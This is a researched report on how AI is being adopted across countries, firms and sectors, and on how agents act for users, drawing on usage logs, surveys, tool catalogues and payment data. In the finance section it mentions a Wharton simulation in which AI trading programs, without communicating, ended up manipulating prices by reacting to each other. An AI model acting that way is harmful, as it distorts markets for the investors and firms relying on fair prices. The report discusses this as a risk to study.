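Claude use is also uneven between countries. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in the previous edition. Use became slightly more even within the United States, where the share of the ten heaviest-using states fell from 40% to 38%. People in lower-income countries tend to hand over whole tasks to Claude more often, even after Anthropic adjusts for differences in the tasks.

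### What OpenAI and Microsoft count

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's national figures with those from OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI samples consumer ChatGPT messages, divides each country's share by its population, and publishes the countries' ranks for 2025. The ranks don't show how much more one country uses ChatGPT than another. They also can't show growth, since every country could double its use and keep the same rank.

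Microsoft estimates the percentage of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. It counts visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Russia's GigaChat and South Korea's CLOVA X. This makes its measure the broadest of the three, and the only one that doesn't depend on the popularity of one company's product. But website visits don't show what task the visitor had in mind. OpenAI's ranks and Microsoft's adoption rates don't show what share of work people hand over entirely to AI, so the evidence on that question comes from Claude users, who are a fairly unusual group. Only 12% of the users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their logs were women.

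Outside researchers mostly have to work with what the companies release. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that such analyses often answer the company's questions rather than the researchers'. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data for them.

### Predicting a country's AI use from its jobs

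Murugan and colleagues tested whether the mix of jobs in a country predicts how much its people use AI. They started with exposure scores, which estimate how much of the work in each occupation current AI could speed up or take over. A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × that occupation's score) ÷ all workers

If half of a country's workers farm, with an exposure score of 0.1, and half work in offices, with a score of 0.5, the country's exposure is 0.3. Across 141 countries, the actual values range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, with India at 0.22 and the United States at 0.32. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing for lack of detailed job data.

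Exposure predicted all three companies' figures well. It accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use (R² = 0.77, 114 countries), 81% in OpenAI's ranks (88 countries) and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rates (106 countries). A country with 0.10 more exposure than another, roughly the United States' lead over India, had about 12 times as much Claude use per person and an adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. These two results suggest that countries differ much more in how heavily people use Claude than in whether they use any AI, although Claude's popularity also varies between countries.

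This result is weaker than it looks, because adding exposure barely improved the fit once Murugan and colleagues had included national income and the share of white-collar workers. In effect, rich countries with many office workers use more AI, and the detailed exposure scores for each occupation add little further information.

### What large companies tell investors

Chatbot logs can't show whether a company has built AI into its operations. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the annual reports from 2016 to 2025 that companies filed with the US securities regulator. They chose these reports because the law prohibits materially false statements in them, which should discourage hype. A keyword search extracted the paragraphs about AI, and the model GPT-5-mini scored each firm from 1 (no current use mentioned) to 5 (AI at the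 core of strategy and embedded across the business). The researchers then checked scores by hand.

In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which requires use in production with expected financial results. The combined 21% was up from 5% in 2022. Technology firms made up two thirds of those that scored 5. Among banks, 85% scored 3, meaning they had put AI into particular products or processes but didn't yet stress its financial effects.

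This test is much stricter than a survey question or a card payment, and a score of 5 is probably the closest these sources come to measuring dependence on AI. The score still depends on what companies choose to write. The payments company Fiserv described using AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention, and scored only 3. Scores can also rise because investors have become more interested in AI and firms have learned to write about it. Across industries, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Ramp's adoption rates in 2025 and 0.76 with earlier Census results, so the sources agree well on which industries lead, but not on how much any of them has adopted AI.

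### Why differences between countries are a weak guide to growth

A country's mix of jobs changes over decades, too slowly to explain how fast American workers' use of generative AI grew between 2024 and 2025. Most of that growth must have come from things the exposure measure holds fixed, such as better products, lower prices and habit. India could therefore reach America's present level of AI use without America's job mix.

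A single measurement of the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries can't show whether it will close. If all countries are on the same S-curve, with the richer ones a few years ahead, much of the gap would close by 2031. But the mix of jobs in each country could limit how much AI it ends up using, and then the gap would last. Only repeated measurements can distinguish these two possibilities. The top 20 countries' share of Claude use rose from 45% to 48%, which is weak evidence against early catching up, but this covers one company's product over a few months.

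Comparisons between firms have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found an average profit margin of 14.4% among technology firms that scored 1, 12.4% among those that scored 3 and 17.4% among those that scored 5. These averages compare different groups of firms, so they don't show that a firm's margin falls while it reorganises and then rises. Profitable companies may also have more money to spend on AI. The rise from 5% to 21% is better evidence about growth, because it comes from scoring largely the same companies every year.

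| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Monthly AI payments by its US business customers | Free tools, personal accounts, AI built into other software, firms that aren't customers |
| Anthropic | Tasks, outputs and delegation in Claude conversations | Other companies' models, users' actual jobs, what happens to the output |
| OpenAI's country ranks | Order of countries by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | Size of the gaps, growth, tasks, business use |
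| Microsoft's adoption rates | Share of working-age people who visit any of 19 AI services | Tasks, delegation, AI built into other software |
| Yu and colleagues | How S&P 500 firms describe their AI use to investors | Smaller and unlisted firms, any use a firm doesn't mention |

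## Studies of single sectors: software, finance, health care, education and government

A bank that uses AI to draft emails counts the same in a national adoption rate as one that uses it to approve loans. Regulators, professional bodies and researchers who study a single sector can ask which tasks AI does there and who checks the results.

Four features of a sector could explain how far AI has spread in it. The first is how easily people can check a result, preferably before it takes effect. The second is how serious an error would be. The third is the law, which may forbid AI from doing a task and determines who is liable when something goes wrong. The fourth is whether AI can read the sector's data and work with the software people already use.

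### Software

Software development is well suited to AI. A programmer who asks for a function that adds sales tax can test it on a hundred prices with known totals in under a second. If the function fails, a coding agent can read the error message and try again without help. Most teams keep every earlier version of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change in minutes. The code and its documentation are already text, and nobody needs a licence to write an ordinary program.

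Software workers use AI heavily. Programming makes up a far larger share of Claude use than of American jobs, and engineering teams dominate the AI spending in Ramp's records.

Many software teams require a second programmer to approve each change. In most companies this is the employer's rule, not a legal requirement, so a manager can relax it at any time. Automatic tests can't fully replace the reviewer because they catch only the faults somebody thought to look for, so a program can pass every test and still let a stranger read the customer database.

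Further uptake would make software companies depend on the three model families that nearly all agents run on. It could also make them depend on AI to maintain their own products. A company whose staff have never read most of its code would struggle to repair it without an agent.

### Finance

Every two years, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey the firms they supervise about their use of AI. The third edition, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put adoption at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. The fourth, published under the same title in October 2026, put it at 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

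In both 2022 and 2024, firms underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In 2022 a further 14% planned to use it, which would have brought the total to 72%, but the total was already higher by 2024. In 2024 a further 10% planned to start within three years, which would have brought the total to 85%, but adoption passed that level within two years. This is only a rough check, because different firms may have answered each time. However, American firms also underestimated their future AI use in 2026, when the Census Bureau asked about their next six months.

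According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI from making trading decisions on its own.

Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves. The 2% represents about two firms, so the true share could easily be two or three times as high. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 2% and 80%.

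The AI Index's single-digit figures for agents are consistent with the 80% because the Index measures use in each business function separately, whereas a bank with just one agent, on its IT help desk, counts towards the 80%. Regulated financial firms in Britain are probably also heavier users than the average organisation.

Trading seems to suit agents in some ways, because market data are plentiful and clean and a trader's profit or loss is known quickly. But the firm sees that result only after it has committed its money, whereas a programmer can test code before releasing it.

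Trading problems can also arise from interactions between firms' AI programs. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs did not communicate, but they could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's moves. Programs that trade on similar signals could also make market swings larger, and a bank that tested only its own agent would miss both problems.

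Regulators may also tighten the rules as agents improve. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported in July that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wanted tougher rules because agent-based banking services were growing.

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that more than half of UK financial firms' most important systems use AI from outside suppliers. In 2024, a third of all AI use cases came from third parties, but that figure included minor uses, so the two figures don't show a trend.

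The underlying computing is more concentrated, with three suppliers accounting for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Their share of the computing itself could be higher or lower, since this figure counts relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. If one of these suppliers sent out a faulty update, risk systems at several banks could go wrong at once, and most of the banks would have to wait for the supplier to explain why.

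According to Wraight, the trade association techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. That seems fair, because a bank that could switch suppliers within a day would have little to fear from using one. Nobody has published how long a switch would take. The Bank of England told a parliamentary inquiry that members of its AI Consortium, a forum for regulators and industry set up in 2025, were working on the risk of concentration among model providers. They are also studying what happens as AI moves into credit assessment and trading.

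### Health care

Health care is harder for AI because a wrong diagnosis can kill, and a doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. Patient records also combine free text, scans and letters from other hospitals, often in programs that don't exchange data. Even so, most doctors in two large surveys use AI.

Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 British general practitioners (GPs) online in January 2026. They found that 52% used generative AI in clinical practice. Earlier surveys had put the rate at 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The doctors who used it did so mainly for paperwork:

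| Task | Share of GPs who use AI | Share of all GPs surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 51% | 27% |
| Taking notes during a consultation | 41% | 21% |
| Referrals | 31% | 16% |
| Writing up notes afterwards | 30% | 16% |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | 28% | 14% |
| Suggesting treatments | 27% | 14% |

The respondents belonged to a website for doctors and each received a £7.50 voucher. The survey closed once about 1,000 had answered, and Blease and colleagues say they cannot tell how well the sample represents all GPs. People who choose to answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues. But the same method produced much lower rates in earlier years, so the recent jump is probably real even if the latest rate is somewhat too high.

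Among users, 70% said AI had reduced their workload. The survey didn't measure by how much, or what share of letters and consultations involved AI.

*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 US physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI, more than double the rate in 2023. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Physicians also used it to draft replies to patients (19%) and to assist with diagnosis (17%). TechTarget gives an overall rate of 72%, from 2,051 physicians, for what appears to be the same survey. Both reports give the same shares for the leading tasks, so those shares are safer to use than the overall rate. The average physician had 2.3 uses for AI, up from 1.1 in 2023.

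In most of these uses, a doctor can check the AI's output before it reaches the patient. This is easy for a letter or a set of notes, because the doctor remembers what the patient said. The check is much weaker for translation, which 18% of the American physicians use AI for, because a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't tell whether the translation is right.

American physicians already seem to depend on one product for part of their reading. The company behind OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions, estimates that 40% of the country's doctors use it every day, though the company has an incentive to overstate the figure. Even if the true share is half that, an error in the tool's summary of a drug's side effects could reach a fifth of American doctors within a day. Physicians also worry about losing skills. O'Reilly reports that 88% had at least some concern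 about this, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about current students and residents.

### A diagnostic system in tests and in clinics

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The test imitates how a doctor investigates a case. The system starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests step by step. A second AI model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the system requests it. The system revises its list of possible diagnoses as evidence comes in, then gives a final diagnosis.

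EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of the cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

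The emergency result matters more for forecasting because it shows that the system's lead doesn't depend on rare diseases. A cheaper version scored 81% on the difficult cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems, so the price of the tests it orders need not be an obstacle.

Clinics use AI for diagnosis far less than these scores might suggest. About one in seven of the British GPs and one in six of the American physicians used it for diagnosis, and a single use was enough to be counted. The GPs' tools were chiefly ChatGPT and the note-taking program Heidi Health, not MAI-DxO, which few if any clinics could have bought.

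Part of the gap is due to delay, but the simulation also leaves out some of the hardest parts of clinical work. The findings are already written down, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Every published case has a disease to find, so the difficult set is of little use for estimating how often the system would send healthy people for needless scans. The physicians also worked alone, though a hospital would normally give such cases to a team of specialists. Because the patients were simulated, the study could not measure whether the diagnoses would improve or harm anyone's health.

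Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients would talk to the system, and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The company hasn't given a start date.

An earlier study in *Science* did include real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises it and concludes that such models could offer good second opinions, but only alongside a doctor until prospective trials confirm the results. The *Science* study tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that newer ones had long overtaken when the results appeared in 2026. Clinical evidence will probably keep lagging behind the models. If the Boston study takes two years and regulators then want a larger trial, AI is unlikely to make diagnoses without a doctor's approval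 in ordinary clinics by the end of 2028. Its use for second opinions could grow much sooner, because doctors can start using it that way immediately.

Among the British GPs, 69% expected generative AI to play at least a moderate role in routine practice within five years (by early 2031), but only 32% expected a major or transformative one.

### Education and government

The business surveys and payment records mostly leave out public bodies, so they are little help with education and government. The four features still suggest where uptake should be fast or slow, but the conclusions that follow are inferred from those features rather than measured.

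In education, AI should spread first in lesson preparation, because a teacher can read through an AI-written worksheet in a few minutes and a mistake in it does little harm. Its use in marking final exams should come much later. A wrong grade can deprive a student of a university place, and the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. Learning itself is the hardest result to check, because pupils who do their homework with a chatbot may hand in better essays while understanding less.

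Schools also control only part of their students' AI use, since students can use a chatbot at home whatever the school decides. Official adoption could therefore stay low while actual use is high, as with workers who use AI that their employers haven't adopted. Adopting more AI would make schools more dependent on the companies that already supply their email and shared documents, because an assistant built into those programs is the easiest to switch on.

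Some government work is also easier to check than other work. An official can check a summary of a long report against the original, but there is no quick way to check a decision on a disability benefit, and a wrongful refusal may come to light only if the claimant appeals. Officials must often be able to give reasons for a decision, and the AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Records may also be in old databases that an agent can't easily read.

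Governments would also come to depend on outside suppliers, but they would be less able than private firms to suspend a service when a supplier fails. While a shop can close its online chat for a week, a benefits office has to keep paying people, so it needs either a second system or enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

### How well the four features explain the order

The ratings below are judgements about typical work in each sector. The last column shows adoption where comparable figures exist.

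| Sector | Checking a result | Cost of an error | Law and liability | Data and software | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often automatic, before release | Usually low and reversible | Few limits | Good | 40% of US information firms |
| Finance | Quick, but often after the event | High, can spread | Strict | Good, some old systems | 34% of US firms |
| Health care | Slow for diagnosis, easy for notes | Very high | Strict, liability unclear | Fragmented | Slightly above the US average for all firms |
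| Education | Easy for materials, hard for learning | Low, except for exams | Mixed | Mixed | No comparable rate |
| Government | Easy for summaries, hard for decisions | High for the citizen | Strict | Often old | No comparable rate |

The features predict software first, then finance, then health care, and the firm surveys show the same order. This match is modest support, because a random guess at the order of three sectors would be right one time in six, and it is easy to find features that fit an order one already knows.

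Physicians use AI more than the danger of a medical mistake would suggest. In the November 2025 survey of American workers, 63% of those in finance used generative AI at work. A few months later, the AMA's figure for physicians was 81%, or 72% on the lower count. However, the two surveys define AI differently, and doctors have more schooling and more paperwork than the average bank employee.

Most of the puzzle is resolved if the features apply to tasks rather than whole sectors. A doctor's letter, like an office email, is easy to check and correct. This would explain why the British GPs were nearly twice as likely to use AI for letters as for diagnosis. Banks likewise use agents widely but keep them out of trading decisions.

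Some uses are still hard to explain. Blease and colleagues found that 47% of the AI users among locums, who fill in at different practices, used it for possible diagnoses, compared with 39% for letters. Among GP partners, who run a practice, the figures were 21% and 56%. Locums therefore favoured diagnosis, which is riskier and harder to check. Only 66 locums used AI, so their percentages are imprecise, but the difference from partners is large. Summarising research, the most common use among American physicians, is also hard to check without reading the research.

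Access to software may explain the difference between partners and locums. A partner can install a note-taking program and connect it to the practice's records. A locum who is there for a day probably can't, but can still open ChatGPT on a phone. Locums also know the patients less well and may have no familiar colleague to ask. If this explanation is right, people still use AI for risky decisions when it is kept out of official systems, and keeping it out may push them towards general chatbots that nobody in the organisation has tested.

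It helps forecasters to watch factors that could change by 2031, such as liability law. The law can change in a single year, whereas the harm from a missed cancer won't lessen. Physicians in the AMA's survey ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI and their use of it. The use of AI in diagnosis could grow faster if the law protected doctors who followed an approved system, or stop if they were liable for every error the system made.

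### Jobs in call centres

Customer service offers a more direct measure of AI's effect on employment. Customer conversations are already text or speech, most mistakes do little harm, and an unhappy customer can ask to speak to a person.

In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

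Timing alone wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT launched in late 2022, after which call centres stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison doesn't rule out causes particular to call centres, such as better self-service websites.

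In the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, employment has grown by contrast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites figures from the national industry association showing that the contact centre and business process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of roughly 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million. The association has nevertheless lowered its 2028 target for the whole outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The new target requires growth of about 4% a year, compared with 9.6% for the old one, so the cut may mostly correct an unrealistic goal.

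Both sets of figures can be right, because companies in rich countries may be closing their own call centres and sending the remaining work abroad. AI could encourage this. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that labour is easier to trade across borders when language barriers are lower. The article also cites research in which an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. The Philippine total also doesn't show how many people firms would have hired without AI.

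The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems that support workers solved per hour by 15%. If every call centre had made that gain and the number of problems had stayed the same, the work would have needed about 13% fewer people. The actual global decline was well under half of that, so either many centres had not made the gain or customers were asking for more help. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large operator, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. If cuts close to that size happen by 2031, employment would probably fall by much more than 5%, even with growing demand.

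Companies that replace their support staff will depend on their AI supplier whenever something unusual happens, such as a recall or data breach that brings in a year's worth of questions in a weekend. Hiring people back would take time. Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers who left their jobs in middle-income countries went to other customer service, sales or office jobs. Many could therefore return at first, but their number will shrink if firms stop training beginners.

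## Field studies of agents acting for users

Most adoption surveys count any use of AI, so they don't measure how often agents act for users or how closely users watch them. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but an experiment could be as small as one employee briefly trying an agent. Better evidence comes from logs of agents' activity, from the people who build agents and, since autumn 2026, from payment companies.

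### How long agents work without a person

The most detailed logs come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studies two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One set covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action such as reading a file or sending a message. Anthropic can't reliably link an API customer's calls into sessions, so it assessed each call separately.

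Anthropic used the length of a turn in Claude Code as a rough measure of autonomy. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

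Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them. That seems plausible, but the 99.9th percentile is a weak guide to typical use. A programmer who gives Claude Code 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once in 20 working days, and a small group of heavy users could account for most such turns. The figure can also change without any change in users' habits, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and an increase in beginners with small jobs makes long turns rarer. Someone may also have been watching during a 45-minute turn.

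The logs also come from a single company, so they exclude agents that run on GPT or Gemini, and people mostly use Claude Code to write software. The flat median is probably better evidence for forecasting ordinary use, although established users' turns could be getting longer while the influx of beginners keeps the median down. The long turns matter more for risk because they give an agent more time to build on its own mistake.

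In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week per user.

People who build agents for companies describe even tighter limits on how long agents work without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Developers often chose this limit deliberately, accepting less capability in exchange for more predictable behaviour. One team's agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, where a wait of several minutes is acceptable because a person would take much longer.

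Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, agent conferences and online courses, so the sample probably over-represents enthusiasts. The interviewed teams were using models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. Developers may well have relaxed the ten-step limit since then, although they set it partly for reasons, such as security, that a better model doesn't remove.

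The two studies differ on where agents work, possibly because they count different things. Pan and colleagues count each system once, however busy it is, and let it belong to several fields. Of the systems they studied, 48% served technology and 44% served finance and banking. Anthropic counts every tool call, so a coding agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times. In its API sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls and no other field for more than a few percent. Agents have therefore reached many sectors, but they are used far more in software engineering than in any other field.

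### How closely people supervise them

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

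Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This fits the most common reason users interrupted, which was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). But the logs don't record how many errors users missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, in which case experience didn't change them much.

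Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval before acting in only 11%.

For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude judge each call from its context:

- About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
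- About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But the estimates may also miss later reviews by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision would be hardest.

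The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of jobs. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 calls per job would take one irreversible action per job on average. An irreversible action can be harmless, as most emails to customers are. Some of the recorded actions may not have happened. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered took place or were part of a test.

Pan and colleagues also found that people were involved in most of the systems they studied. About 52% of the systems served the company's own employees, who can catch an error before it reaches a customer. 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's output, and three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark. Human attention is therefore the main protection against errors in many of these systems, and it is hard to sustain as the volume of work grows.

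Outsiders can check little of this. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on the safety of the 30 products and found none for 135 of 240 entries. Only four products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. Most of the 30 products don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. The researchers read documents and wrote to developers but did not test the products, so a safeguard may exist even where an entry is empty. The 2024 edition used different criteria for including products, so the two years' results can't be compared directly.

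### Tools that read and tools that act

An agent can only do what its tools allow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package them in MCP servers, small programs that each usually connect to one service. A calendar server, for example, might include one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them.

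Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Looking up a bank balance is perception, working out which bill to pay first is reasoning, and sending the money is action. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36% of available tools, so developers were choosing them well out of proportion to supply.

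The number of tool servers that could make payments also grew, from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study. Stein gives 1,578 for February. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover.

This growth measures what developers have built, which can differ greatly from what people use. Publishing a server takes little effort, and AI has made it easier. Coding agents helped write 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so supply can rise sharply without any rise in demand. Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of the catalogue but only 4% of downloads.

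Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Stein could match them to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. Download figures are counts of installations, so they can overstate use. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new machine each morning, for example, may install the same server every time. The figures are just as likely to understate use, because some agents use remote servers that need no download.

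The payment count can also miss purchases by agents that control a browser, because they can fill in a shop's checkout form without a payment tool. This gap will probably widen. Stein warns that if general-purpose tools keep spreading, tool counts will become less useful for learning what agents do in particular sectors.

Published tools are more useful as an early warning of what consumer products may soon do. Somebody published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. If payment tools spread at a similar pace, one that only developers use today could be in a consumer product within a year.

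### How an agent buys something

Meta introduced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. A user might ask it for black running shoes in size 9, under $120, by Friday. The agent could misread or forget these limits, and other software can enforce them more reliably. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes an app called Allowance that lets customers restrict how much an agent may spend, where and when, and logs every purchase.

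The agent then searches for shoes and compares them. It can choose only from shops that allow it access and whose prices and stock it can read. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The comparison might therefore leave out the best pair, and a user who sees only the agent's choice cannot tell whether it did.

*Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, describes two ways agents place orders with online shops. ChatGPT and Google's agent mostly use commerce protocols (OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol), through which a shop gives the agent direct access to its checkout. Muse, xAI's Grok and a newer agent called Instinct use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, adding items to the cart and filling in forms. This works at shops that don't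 support the protocols, but the agent looks much like a malicious bot to the shop's defences. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a similar standard, Web Bot Auth, address this by letting an agent sign its requests to prove its identity.

The agent then has to pay, ideally without being given the user's card number. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026) reports that Link pays directly at more than a million businesses and issues a virtual card for shops that don't support it. Muse does not keep the user's card details, so an attacker who took control of the agent couldn't simply read them.

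The user approves the purchase in the chat before the payment goes through. This puts the purchase at level 4 of the autonomy scale, where the user may approve without checking carefully.

Disputes are the least settled part, and the law is still unclear on who should bear the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong. A user can return shoes that don't fit, and a bank would normally reverse a charge made by a thief. An agent that orders the wrong shoes falls between these cases, because the user authorised the agent and may even have tapped "approve". The record of the instruction and the approval then becomes the main evidence. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) links to a TechCrunch report from November that more banks are telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even after a hack.

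Many agents already depend on the same wallet, Link. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* in October that it powered about 200 of them. Yang, in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes how Stripe's lead in agent payments has worried the credit card companies. The larger concern for planners is that a fault in Link could stop many agents from paying at once, or make them all pay incorrectly.

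Agents may be better suited to company purchasing than to shopping for consumer goods such as shoes. Firms already write down who may buy what and at what price, and PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument in September. An agent can follow a purchasing policy more easily than it can guess a person's taste.

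### How many purchases agents make

Reports on AI shopping often combine three quantities. A referral is a shopper who clicks through from a chatbot to a shop and buys there themselves. An "AI-influenced" sale is one in which AI played any part. An agent purchase is an order the agent placed itself. In December 2025, Nawrocki (2025) attributed a record Black Friday partly to "agentic AI", but the evidence was a rise of more than 800% in visits from AI tools to American shopping sites, which were referrals because people did the buying.

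Retailers can't reliably connect AI referrals with sales because a shopper may discover a retailer through an agent and buy elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026).

Purchases by AI agents were very rare at the end of 2026. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts them at about one order in 6,150, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments during the same period a year earlier. If that total hardly changed, agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000 of Stripe's payments.

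These two results are roughly consistent. On Forter's network, the average agent order was $218 and the average direct purchase was $98. If agents place one order in 6,150, and their orders are a little over twice the usual size, they would account for about one dollar in 2,800 spent. At $218 an order, Stripe's $20 million would be roughly 90,000 orders, a tiny number compared with the 300 million people who use Link. Stripe's total may be slightly low, since Konrad noted in October that OpenAI did not yet use Link for agent purchases.

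| What was measured | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have used AI for at least one shopping task | 54% | Reported Nov 2026 | Wahba |
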